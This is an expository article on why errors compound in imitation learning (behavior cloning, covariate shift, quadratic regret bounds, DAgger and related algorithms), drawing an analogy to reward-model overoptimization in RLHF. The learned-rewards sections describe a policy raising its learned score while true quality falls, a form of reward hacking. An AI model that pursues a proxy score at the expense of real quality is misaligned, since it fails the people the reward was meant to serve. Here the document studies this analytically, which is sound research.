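# Compounding error in imitation learning as a precedent for reward-model regret

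## Imitation, learned rewards and the shift in data

Imitation learning trains a controller from examples of an expert at work. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, which fits a function to recordings of what the expert saw and did so that it predicts the expert's actions from what the expert saw. Suppose a good driver does a hundred laps of a circuit while a camera films the road and a sensor records the steering, and a neural network then learns to match the driver's steering to each image. Because the driver keeps to the middle of the lane on every lap, the recordings contain no view from the edge of the road and no example of steering back from there. When the network drives, a small error can carry the car to the edge, where the training data don't determine how the network will steer.

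A similar gap appears when developers train a language model against a learned reward, a function fitted to human judgements as a proxy for what people want. The function can be accurate on the outputs people judged but wrong on those the model produces as it trains. Around 2010, imitation learning theorists worked out how much such a gap can hurt performance and how to close it. Their results are a natural starting point for studying learned rewards, but how far they apply depends on how similar the two gaps are.

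### An observation from 1989

The driver's problem is about as old as neural-network driving. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) described a small network that steered the Navlab, a van at Carnegie Mellon University, along a 400-metre path at half a metre per second. He had trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images that varied the vehicle's distance from the road centre, so this network had seen the road from off-centre. He planned to train the next version on a human's driving, and warned that it would need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

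Pomerleau also tested the network in two ways. On new artificial images, its steering came within two output units (out of 45) of the right answer about 90% of the time. He then let the network drive down a simulated road, where its own steering determined which image came next, and called this the more informative test.

He carried out his plan in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove the van for about five minutes while the network trained on the live camera images. Because the driver kept to the centre, software made fourteen extra copies of each image, shifted sideways in steps of 0.25 metres up to 1.75 metres either way, and corrected the steering label for each shift. The trained network drove the van at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour. This method works because the correct steering for a displaced van can be calculated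 from geometry, without anyone driving there, but most tasks don't allow such a calculation.

### State, policy, return and regret

A *state* is the situation at one moment, which for the driver means the car's position on the road, heading and speed. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, such as steering at a certain angle and pressing the throttle by a certain amount. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. The good driver's policy is π*, and the policy the network learned from the recordings is π̂.

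The *horizon* T is the number of steps in one episode, and even a short episode can have many. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy that makes twenty decisions a second in a driving simulator, so a one-minute drive has T = 1,200.

The policy receives a *reward* between 0 and 1 at each step, say 1 when the car is in its lane and 0 otherwise. The *return* J(π) is the expected total reward over an episode in which π acts. If the good driver stays in the lane for the whole minute, J(π*) = 1,200. If the network stays in the lane for 400 steps, then leaves the road and never gets back, J(π̂) = 400. *Regret* is the difference J(π*) − J(π̂), which is 800 here.

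The *state distribution* d_π records how often each state comes up when π is acting, averaged over the episode. Under the good driver, states off the road have a share of zero. Under the network in the example, they have a share of two thirds. With this notation the return takes a short form, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write with costs in place of rewards:

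J(π) = T × (average reward per step, with states drawn from d_π and actions from π)

The policy affects this expression both by choosing the action in each state and by determining which states it reaches. Behavior cloning addresses only the choice of action.

### Why held-out error can mislead

Supervised learning normally assumes that the training examples and the examples met in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. For example, when a program reads handwritten postcodes, its answer for one envelope doesn't affect which envelope comes next. So if it misreads 1% of a random sample held back from training, its makers can expect it to misread about 1% of the post.

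Ross and colleagues point out that a policy breaks this assumption when it acts, because its predictions affect its later inputs. Behavior cloning makes the error small on average over d_π*, the states the good driver visited, but the return depends on d_π̂, the states the network visits. This is *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change between training and use while the correct answer for each input stays the same. The good driver would know what to do at the edge of the road, but the recordings don't include that situation.

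Minimizing the error on d_π̂ directly is difficult because d_π̂ changes with every change to the policy. Without a known model of the car and the road, the only way to learn about d_π̂ is to run the policy and observe which states it reaches. Ross and colleagues add that the optimization problem is non-convex even when the error in each single state is a convex function of the policy, so a search can settle on a poor solution.

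Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, credit Pomerleau's 1989 paper with the first observation of this feedback-driven shift. They describe an especially tight feedback loop, in which a driving network receives its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always braking now, so repeating the last action predicts the driver's behavior very well. But if the network brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input, it brakes again, and the car stays where it is. Other researchers had attributed such failures to confusion about cause and effect. Spencer and colleagues reply that in these cases the learner observes all the relevant variables, so there is no hidden common cause, and that covariate shift explains the failures.

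Recent driving models can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades a planned path through a recorded scene, and on AlpaSim, a simulator that renders the view from the car's actual position. DrivoR had one of the best NAVSIM scores, 93.7, but scored zero in 217 of 433 AlpaSim scenes. In 140 of those, the car left the road or its route. A model trained in AlpaSim had a lower NAVSIM score, 88.6, but scored zero in only 63 scenes.

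Some of that difference comes from the unfamiliar cameras and rendered images DrivoR was tested on, not from the models' own mistakes. A comparison within one system better isolates the effect of those mistakes. Gao and colleagues took openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance model, and trained it further on human driving logs alone, after which it scored zero on 91 scenes. When they added states that the policy itself had reached in simulation, the number fell to about 35. Most of the improvement came from samples in which a teacher program showed how to return to the right line, much as Pomerleau had predicted. Without those samples, the policy did little better than the one trained on logs. Gao and colleagues developed their method on these same scenes, so the exact numbers probably overstate the improvement.

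A cloned policy can still succeed. Kieto trained one on about 3.3 hours of simulated driving and reports, from personal observation rather than logged measurements, that it drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside the training set. At twenty decisions a second, it made 72,000 decisions an hour, each in a situation that its earlier decisions had produced. The roads were empty, and the policy received a description of the lane ahead from the simulator's map. Each recording also began with the car out of place by up to a quarter of a metre and three degrees, so the data included small recoveries, though Kieto does not claim that they explain the result. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly concludes that, for robots in general, low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, and that the outcome depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the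 robot will meet.

### Learned rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models to suit their users, replaces the expert's actions with people's judgements. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual procedure. Developers start with a *reference policy*, π_ref, a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. They sample pairs of answers from it and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They then fit a *reward model* r̂, which gives every answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

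probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score highly, usually with a *KL penalty* for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A smaller β lets the policy move further.

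In the terms used for the driver, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so an episode has a single step. Described this way, the drift happens over the course of training rather than within an answer. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the policy's answers become less like those that people compared. The score keeps rising while the quality that people would see in the answers levels off or falls. When the true reward falls as the learned one rises, this is called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made it measurable in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the human judges, so they could look up the true reward at any point.

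Ackermann and colleagues also built an example simple enough to plot. An action is a point on a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square, and the initial policy samples points from a round cloud in the middle. The reward model is a very small network fitted to comparisons between points from the cloud. It ranks pairs from the cloud well, but as the policy is trained toward higher scores and moves away, the model ranks the policy's own points less accurately. The true reward rises for a while and then declines. The true surface never changes, so this is covariate shift again. More comparisons from the same cloud would not fix the problem either, because the network is too simple to match the whole surface, and the best fit to the middle of the square is generally not the best fit to the region where the policy ends up.

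### Training error times a transfer factor

The driver and the reward model now have the same difficulty. Somebody measures an error on one distribution, and performance depends on the error on another. Any guarantee has to carry the first number over to the second, and so it takes the form

error in use ≤ training error × transfer factor

Suppose states near the edge of the road make up 0.1% of the good driver's laps, and the network steers wrongly in half of them. These mistakes add 0.05 percentage points to its training error, too little to notice. Now suppose that when the network drives, it spends 40% of its time near the edge. The same mistakes then add 20 percentage points to its error, 400 times as much. The factor of 400 is the ratio of the two shares, 40% to 0.1%.

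The same calculation works for every kind of state or answer. If each error is weighted by the ratio of its input's frequency in use to its frequency in training, the average over the training data becomes the average in use. A guarantee has to summarise these ratios in one number. Spencer and colleagues use the largest ratio between the learner's state distribution and the expert's. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the square root of the average squared ratio over the reward model's training data, which they call a coverage coefficient and describe as an amplification factor. Both numbers are infinite if the policy reaches inputs that the training data could never contain, and then even a tiny training error gives no useful bound on the error in use.

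Tang and colleagues also separate two sources of shift. The prompts that users type may differ from the prompts in the comparison data, and the policy's answers may differ from the reference policy's. Similarly, a driving policy's inputs can shift because somebody fits a new camera to the car or because the policy steers the car to the edge of the road. Outside changes can do a lot of harm, but the comparison between imitation and learned rewards concerns the shift that the policy itself causes.

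That comparison depends on what determines the transfer factor, which in imitation is the learner's own error. A network that copied the good driver perfectly would visit exactly the same states as the driver, so the factor would be 1. The network can reach unfamiliar states only by making mistakes, so reducing the training error also limits the shift, even though the total cost can grow with the square of T in the worst case.

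Training on a learned reward moves the policy away from the reference policy. This happens even if the reward model predicts nearly every comparison correctly, because the higher scores are elsewhere. How far the policy moves depends on β or on an explicit limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses such a limit, a budget K on the policy's divergence from the reference policy, and treats it as separate from M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The paper advises developers to set K according to M, allowing less divergence when there is less data. This is sensible advice, but developers have to follow it, since a K set too high will let the policy move far from its data however well the reward model fits.

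## Why an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the task length

If a driving policy trained by imitation can reach unfamiliar states only through its own mistakes, its error rate should limit how much those states can worsen its performance. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved such a limit, which grows with the square of the episode's length.

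Here π* is the expert and π̂ the learner. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over d_π*, the states the expert visits. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ T²ε

Two steering angles are almost never exactly equal, so ε makes most sense when there are only a few possible actions. Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) explains the result with a driver who can only steer left or right.

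The one-minute drive has T = 1,200 steps. Suppose the network disagrees with the good driver once in every 10,000 decisions on the good driver's laps, so ε = 0.0001. If that rate also held when the network drove, the network would make an average of Tε = 0.12 mistakes per drive. The theorem allows regret of up to T²ε = 144 steps, or 12% of the drive.

### Leaving the expert's path

To see where the bound comes from, suppose two identical cars start together, one driven by the expert and the other by the learner. Random events, such as gusts of wind, affect both cars in the same way. The cars stay in the same state until the learner first chooses a different action from the expert, so the learner makes its first mistake in a state the expert has also reached. The training error covers this first mistake, even if it covers none of the later ones.

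Now let ε_t be the probability of disagreement in the states the expert visits at step t. The average of these numbers over the episode is ε, so they add up to Tε. The learner's first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε_t. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*), so

chance that the learner has made a mistake by step t ≤ ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_t ≤ Tε

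In the example, if the disagreements are spread evenly, this chance is at most 6% halfway through the drive and at most 12% at the end.

The same sum limits the covariate shift. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no states in common. At every step, the two cars are in the same state with probability at least 1 − Tε, so no set of states can be more than Tε likelier for one car than for the other. Averaging over the episode gives

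total variation distance between d_π̂ and d_π* ≤ Tε

So if the good driver is never near the edge of the road, the network can spend at most 12% of its time there. Ross and colleagues later used the same argument for a policy that, at each step, has a small probability of letting the expert choose the action. The states this policy visits differ by at most T times that probability from those visited by a policy that never lets the expert choose.

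The learner can lose at most 1 at any step, and only if it has made a mistake by then, so its expected loss at each step is at most Tε. Over T steps, the expected loss is at most T × Tε = T²ε. One factor of T is the number of steps at which the learner can leave the expert's path, and the other is the number of steps that leaving it can affect. Wrong actions taken while the two cars are still together account for at most Tε of the total, or 0.12 steps in the example. The rest of the loss comes after the cars separate, when the learner is in different states from the expert.

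This argument gives a finite bound even when the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, whereas a guarantee based on frequency ratios does not. A step can lose at most 1, so it is enough to assume that loss at every step in such states and bound how often the learner reaches them.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, reached the same bound at about the same time by sorting whole episodes into two groups. An episode is good if the learner's policy matches the expert's in every state visited, and bad otherwise. Good episodes are equally likely under both policies, so they contribute the same reward to each. If the policies differ with probability at most ε at every step, at most a share Tε of the expert's episodes are bad. Each bad episode has a reward of at most T, so the bound is again T²ε. This version requires a limit on the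 error at every step, whereas Ross and Bagnell's requires only a limit on the average error.

Syed and Schapire also considered experts who don't always do the same thing in the same state. If an expert tosses a coin to decide whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both ways are equally good, a learner that always passes on the left disagrees with the expert half the time but does just as well. But other disagreements with such an expert could be harmful, and we can't tell which kind they are from the error rate alone. For a deterministic learner and an arbitrary expert, their bound is 2√ε × T². With ε = 1/10,000, that is 200 times as large as T²ε. If the expert is close to optimal, they can replace this bound with 4εT³ plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy. The 4εT³ term shrinks faster than 2√ε × T² as the error falls, but grows faster with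 the length of the task.

### An error that lasts until the next one

An upper bound could be far too pessimistic, so it matters whether any task comes close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence one output at a time. During training, the program receives the correct previous output as an input and makes an error with probability ε. In use, it receives its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be

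T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

An error that persists until a second error cancels it produces exactly this formula. Suppose someone in another room tracks whether a light is on by listening for clicks of the switch. Each click reverses the light, and at each step the listener has a probability ε of missing a click or imagining one. If somebody told the listener the light's true state before every step, each answer would be wrong with probability ε. Without that help, the listener works from the previous answer, so after one mishearing, every answer is wrong until the listener mishears again.

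Let p_t be the probability that the answer at step t is wrong, with p_0 = 0. The answer is wrong if the previous one was right and the listener mishears, or if the previous one was wrong and the listener hears correctly:

p_t = (1 − p_{t−1}) × ε + p_{t−1} × (1 − ε)

Rearranging gives 1 − 2p_t = (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2p_{t−1}). The quantity 1 − 2p_t starts at 1 and shrinks by the same factor at every step, so

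p_t = (1 − (1−2ε)^t)/2

The sum of p_t from step 1 to step T is a geometric series, and it adds up to Kääriäinen's formula.

Vodrahalli's (2017) lecture notes, *Imitation Learning*, use a similar example with two buttons marked 0 and 1. In each round, the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1, and the correct button depends on both the picture and the previous button. The example works if "the previous button" means the one that was correct, since a learner that has pressed the wrong button will then apply the correct rule to the wrong input. The learner has to make another mistake to recover, and the expert's record contains no example of this because the expert makes no mistakes.

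In some tasks, the learner cannot recover from an error. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic growth by considering when the first error occurs. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it then gets no reward from that step on, it loses T − t + 1. Multiplying this loss by its probability and summing over all steps gives the expected loss.

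With ε = 0.001, the two examples compare with the theorem as follows:

| Steps (T) | Expected mistakes with the correct previous output supplied | Expected mistakes from the learner's own previous output | Expected steps lost if the first error is final | Theorem's limit (T²ε, or T if smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 70.5 | 160 |
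| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,751 | 9,001 | 10,000 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps doubles the number of mistakes when the program has the correct previous output, but multiplies it by 3.7 when the program relies on its own output. On short sequences, both examples reach about half the theorem's limit, because an error at a random step spoils half the sequence on average.

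The growth slows on long sequences because mistakes can't outnumber steps. In the light example, the listener is eventually wrong about half the time. If the learner can't recover from its first error, it eventually gets almost every step wrong.

### An error at the first step

Ross and Bagnell's own example reaches the full T²ε. Ross and colleagues give its total cost as (1 − Tε) times the expert's cost, plus T²ε. If a step's cost is 1 minus its reward, this becomes

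J(π̂) = (1 − Tε) × J(π*)

A fork at the start of the road produces the same numbers. Suppose the expert always takes the left branch and gets a reward of 1 at every step, while the right branch gives no reward and never rejoins the left. The learner turns right with probability Tε and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate averaged over the whole drive is ε, since the fork is one of T steps. But a wrong turn loses the reward from all T steps, so the expected regret is T²ε. With T = 1,200 and ε = 1/10,000, the learner takes the wrong branch 12% of the time and its expected regret is 144, exactly the theorem's limit.

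If a learner had the same average error but made all its mistakes at the last step, it would lose at most 0.12. So two policies with equal scores on the expert's data can differ in regret by a factor of 1,200, depending on when their mistakes come and how much loss each one causes. The theorem's bound depends on the learner only through ε, so it has to cover the worse of the two.

### What a small error rate can guarantee

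Regret cannot exceed T when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so Rajaraman and colleagues write the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant factor. Once ε reaches 1/T, the bound is no lower than the maximum possible regret. For the one-minute drive, that happens at one disagreement in 1,200 decisions. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the drive, or 12 steps, the network must disagree no more than once in 120,000 decisions. If regret grew only as Tε, one disagreement in 100 decisions would meet the same target.

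Those requirements are strict, and in many tasks mistakes do less damage. Bagnell recommends treating T as an effective horizon, meaning how long a mistake can have consequences, and not necessarily as the number of decisions in the task. Suppose the consequences of any mistake always end within 40 steps, or two seconds of driving, after which the learner is back where the expert would have been. Then each mistake can spoil at most 40 steps, and the regret is at most 40 × Tε. At one disagreement in 1,000 decisions, this gives 48 steps, while T²ε gives 1,440, which is more than the whole drive. The consequences include any further mistakes the learner makes because of the first, so the 40-step limit does not hold if the network keeps steering the car out of its lane, even if the car would otherwise drift back in two seconds. How well an expert could recover after one wrong action is a separate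 quantity, called *recoverability*, which matters most when the expert can label the learner's own states.

Even with a short effective horizon, cloning can do badly. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a lap takes about 1,000 decisions. The track floats in space, and the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle, so one fall can't spoil the rest of the lap. Bagnell reports that the cloned controller still fell about three or four times a lap. Its error on held-out data was close to its training error, so it had not just memorized its examples. More laps from the human driver didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries.

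In handwriting recognition, by contrast, Ross and colleagues had a program read words one letter at a time, using the image of each letter and its own guess at the previous one. This is the same kind of feedback as in Kääriäinen's example, and the program had trained with the correct previous letter always supplied. It still read 83.6% of letters correctly, compared with 82% for a program that read each letter on its own. A wrong guess could mislead the program about the next letter, but the program also had that letter's image, and Ross and colleagues note that the previous guess made up only a small part of the input.

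The theorem gives the worst regret consistent with a given training error ε. A particular cloned policy may do better, and the theorem does not determine how small ε will be after a given number of demonstrations. Under some conditions, bounds that start from log loss, a different measure of training error, can avoid the quadratic growth. Researchers nevertheless often write as if cloning always produced it. For instance, *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) names quadratically compounding errors as the obstacle for offline methods such as behavior cloning.

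Ross and Bagnell's example assumes the learner's error rather than deriving it from a number of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an actual cloning algorithm would have zero regret in this example after seeing one expert episode. In the fork version, one drive shows that the expert turns left. The example proves that nobody can improve the T² in a bound that uses only ε, but it doesn't prove that cloning needs many demonstrations.

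Rajaraman and colleagues studied whether the quadratic growth is avoidable by asking how well any learner could do with a fixed number of expert episodes, N. They considered tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. In the hardest such tasks, every learner has a regret of at least about |S|T²/N. Cloning achieves this rate, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor across all such tasks. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert questions while learning.

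*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains why those tasks are so hard. At each step, the learner has about a |S|/N chance of meeting a state for which it has no demonstration. It also doesn't know where its actions lead, so it can't plan a way back after choosing the wrong one. The chance that it has gone wrong therefore grows to about |S|t/N by step t, and summing this over the episode gives the T² again.

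A learner that knows exactly how every action changes the state, as it might in a simulator, can look for actions that undo its earlier mistakes, even without new demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues show that an algorithm with this knowledge has a regret of at most about |S|T^(3/2)/N. Making the task four times as long multiplies this bound by eight, compared with sixteen for cloning. They also prove that, with three or more states, no algorithm can improve on the power of 3/2 in the worst case without a further assumption, such as that the expert's policy is optimal.

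## Expert labels on the learner's own states: DAgger and its relatives

More laps driven by the expert can't teach a network to steer back from the edge of the road. A more direct approach is to let the network drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each. Several algorithms do this, and one theorem bounds the regret of any policy they produce.

In that theorem π* is still the expert and π̂ the learner, but ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over d_π̂, the states the learner itself visits. So ε now includes the mistakes the network makes near the edge of the road.

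### Handing over one step later each time

Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the episode. *Recoverability*, written u, is the most return that one such action can cost in any state the learner can reach. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ uTε

The proof compares a series of drives in which the learner hands over to the expert later and later. Let J_k be the expected return when the learner controls the first k steps and the expert controls the rest. Then J_0 is the expert's return and J_T is the learner's, and we can write the regret as a sum of small changes:

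J(π*) − J(π̂) = (J_0 − J_1) + (J_1 − J_2) + … + (J_{T−1} − J_T)

In this telescoping sum, every quantity except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain.

Each change, J_{t−1} − J_t, compares two drives that differ only in who acts at step t, the expert in the first and the learner in the second. The learner controls the first t − 1 steps of both, so both reach step t with the same distribution of states, the learner's own. The expert controls both from step t + 1 onward. The expected returns therefore differ only when the learner picks a different action from the expert at step t, and the learner then loses at most u. The change is at most u × ε_t, where ε_t is the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t of its own drive. These probabilities add up to Tε, so the regret is at most uTε.

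The proof of the T²ε bound had to assume the worst possible outcome once the learner left the expert's path, because the training error did not measure what the learner did afterwards. Here the error rate covers those later states too. Each mistake counts once, for the damage it would do if the expert took over right after it, and later mistakes count separately.

The equation behind this argument, known as the policy difference lemma, holds for any two policies. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) credits it to Kakade and Langford.

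### When the expert can recover

How much the theorem helps depends on u. Suppose a wrong turn of the wheel causes a loss of at most 1 in the first step, and the loss then halves every second as the good driver steers back. At twenty steps a second, the losses add up to about 29, so u is about 29. If the network disagrees with the driver once in 1,000 decisions on its own drives, its regret over a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps is at most 29 × 1.2, or about 35 steps. If the same error rate were measured on the good driver's laps instead, the T²ε bound would be 1,440 steps, which is more than the whole drive.

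Ross and colleagues note that, in general, if the expert can get back within a few steps to roughly where it would have been anyway, u stays about the same however long the episode is, and regret grows only in proportion to T. They also point out that u is at most 1 when the loss counts only disagreements with the expert, because a wrong action then adds 1 to the loss and the expert makes no mistakes after taking over.

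The fork in the road is the other extreme. The expert always turns left, and the right branch never rejoins the left. A driver who takes over on the right branch cannot get back, so u = T and the bound is again T²ε. The learner in that example loses exactly this much, so expert labels on its own states give no better guarantee than cloning. Liu and colleagues argue that risky tasks are often like this, because u is small only when no wrong action does much damage.

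### Forward training and SMILe

The theorem assumes a policy with a low error rate on its own states, but it doesn't give a method for finding one. The problem is circular because we need the learner's states to train it, and we don't know those states until we have trained it.

*Forward training*, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, avoids the circle by training a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns from the expert's actions in the starting states. The trainer then runs it for one step, asks the expert what to do in the resulting states, and trains a second policy on the answers. Running the first policy and then the second produces the states for training the third, and so on to step T. Later policies can't change the states at step t, so each policy trains on exactly the distribution of states it will meet in use. But the one-minute drive would need 1,200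 policies, trained one after another, and the trainer couldn't stop early because the remaining steps would have no policy.

Their other algorithm, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), produces one policy for all steps and changes it slowly. It starts with the expert in full control. In each round, the trainer runs the current mixture, trains a new policy to copy the expert on the states the mixture visited, and transfers a little of the expert's share to the new policy. With a mixing rate α, the expert's share after n rounds is (1 − α)^n. At the end, the trainer removes the expert and scales up the other shares so that they sum to one.

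Each round changes the mixture only slightly, so the new policy trains on states close to those the mixture will visit next. Ross and Bagnell prove that regret grows almost linearly with T for some kinds of task, but the proof requires α on the order of 1/T² and about T² log T rounds. The final policy also keeps choosing at random among all the policies it contains. With α = 0.1 and twenty rounds, the first policy, an ordinary clone of the expert, still makes about 11% of the decisions.

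### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, keeps the data from earlier rounds and replaces the old policy with a new one each time. The full loop is:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂_1.
2. In round i, form a policy π_i that lets the expert choose the action with probability β_i at each step, and otherwise lets π̂_i choose.
3. Run π_i for one or more episodes and record every state it visits.
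4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, including the ones where π̂_i did the acting.
5. Add these pairs of states and actions to D.
6. Train π̂_{i+1} by supervised learning on the whole of D, then go back to step 2.
7. After N rounds, return whichever policy performs best in validation.

The mixing rate β_i (unrelated to the KL penalty β used in training on a learned reward) is usually 1 in the first round, so DAgger begins by cloning the expert. After that, it can drop to 0 or shrink by a constant factor each round. An early policy may make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy would never visit, and letting the expert take some of the steps reduces the time spent there. The theory requires only that the average of β_i over all rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, with no mixing after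 the first round, often works best.

### Why low online regret is enough

Ross and colleagues use a result from online learning, the theory of making repeated choices before seeing their consequences, to rule out the loop going on forever without improving. It might seem that this could happen, because each new policy visits new states, makes new mistakes there, and leads to another policy with different mistakes.

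A commuter chooses a route every morning before learning where the traffic jams are. The commuter's *online regret* is their average delay minus the average delay of the best single route in hindsight. This differs from the regret J(π*) − J(π̂). An algorithm has *no regret* if its online regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary decides where the jams will be.

*Follow-the-leader* is the rule of choosing whatever would have done best so far. It can fail badly. If the traffic jam is always on whichever of two routes has the better record, a commuter who follows this rule hits a jam every day, while one who always takes the same route hits one about every other day.

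The rule works when the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards like a bowl. Suppose the choice is a steering angle and the loss is the squared distance from the correct angle. The best choice so far is then the average of the correct angles seen, and after a hundred rounds one more angle moves this average by only about a hundredth of the difference between them. The choice made before each round is nearly as good as the best choice in hindsight, so the average online regret falls roughly as 1/N.

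DAgger is follow-the-leader applied to policies, because it retrains on all the data so far. The loss in round i is the error rate on the states visited in that round, though in practice the learner minimizes a convex upper bound on it. The online guarantee holds wherever the losses come from, so it applies even though the learner's own choice of policy determines which states are visited.

Let γ_N be the average online regret after N rounds, and let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves over the states from all N rounds. If the expert takes no steps during data collection, the loss of π̂_i in round i is its error on its own states, so

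average over the rounds of π̂_i's error on its own states = ε_N + γ_N

At least one of the policies must do as well as the average. That policy has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states, so its regret is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N) by the uTε theorem. It may not be the last policy, so the loop ends with a validation step.

If the expert takes some of the steps, the recorded states differ slightly from those the learner would reach alone. This adds an error that depends on β_i and shrinks over the rounds, provided β_i falls quickly enough.

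For the online regret to add no more than a constant to the total, the number of rounds N must be on the order of uT, ignoring logarithms and assuming unlimited data in each round. In the driving example, that is around 35,000 rounds. With only a few episodes per round, the proven bound on N rises to the order of u²T², though Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to reduce it. DAgger succeeded in their experiments with twenty rounds, far fewer than the guarantee requires.

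### One policy for all the states visited

The guarantee depends on ε_N, the error of the best single policy in the class on the combined data. The online learning argument shows that DAgger will do about as well as that policy, so the guarantee is weak if no policy fits those data well. Ross and colleagues therefore assume that, for any distribution of states, some policy in the class has a small error. This strong assumption is easy to overlook because it is hidden in the definition of ε_N.

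In the earlier example, a listener in another room tracks whether a light is on from the clicks of its switch. An expert who can see the light can correct every answer. One wrong answer adds only 1 to the total error if the expert answers from then on, so u = 1. But the listener can't detect an earlier mishearing from the clicks alone, so over a long sequence the listener is still wrong about half the time, however many corrections the expert provides. The bound is then about T/2, which is correct but no better than guessing.

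The policy class can also be too simple. A linear controller may have to steer gently in the middle of the road and sharply near the edge, and if one set of weights can't do both, training on examples from the edge will make it drive worse in the middle. The combined data also include the states visited by every earlier policy, so the controller may lose accuracy by fitting states it would no longer visit.

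Neural networks can fit far more, but they break a different assumption. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) points out that the loss is no longer convex in the network's parameters, so a no-regret algorithm may not be available. The paper replaces full retraining in each round with small gradient steps. In its experiments, the resulting policies were as good as the expert and sometimes better, but the earlier guarantee does not cover this method. The same gap between theory and practice exists when DAgger trains a language model, and it also matters when people use the loop to collect data for a model of the environment or new comparisons for a reward model.

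### Weighing mistakes by what they cost

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, which can go wrong when some are much more serious than others. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert just holds the wheel straight, which is easy to copy, so a learner trained only to agree with the expert might learn to drive off immediately. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), runs the learner up to a random time, tries an action there, hands control to the expert, and records the *cost-to-go*, which is the total cost from that point to the end. It then trains the learner to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. Since the training error now includes the damage each mistake does, the regret bound is T times that error plus terms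 that vanish over the rounds, with no separate factor of u. The method can still fail when the learner is unable to copy the expert. If the expert takes a short road along a cliff, and no policy in the class can drive that road safely, AggreVaTe may send the learner down it even though the learner could have managed a longer, safer road.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues also tried SMILe and DAgger in Super Tux Kart, where the cloned controller kept falling off the track however much data it had. Each method got one lap of new data per round. After twenty rounds, the SMILe controller still fell about twice a lap, partly because it sometimes used one of its poorer policies. The DAgger controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. All three methods used the same kind of linear controller, and Ross and colleagues compared them at equal amounts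 of data, so the improvement came from which states the human had labelled.

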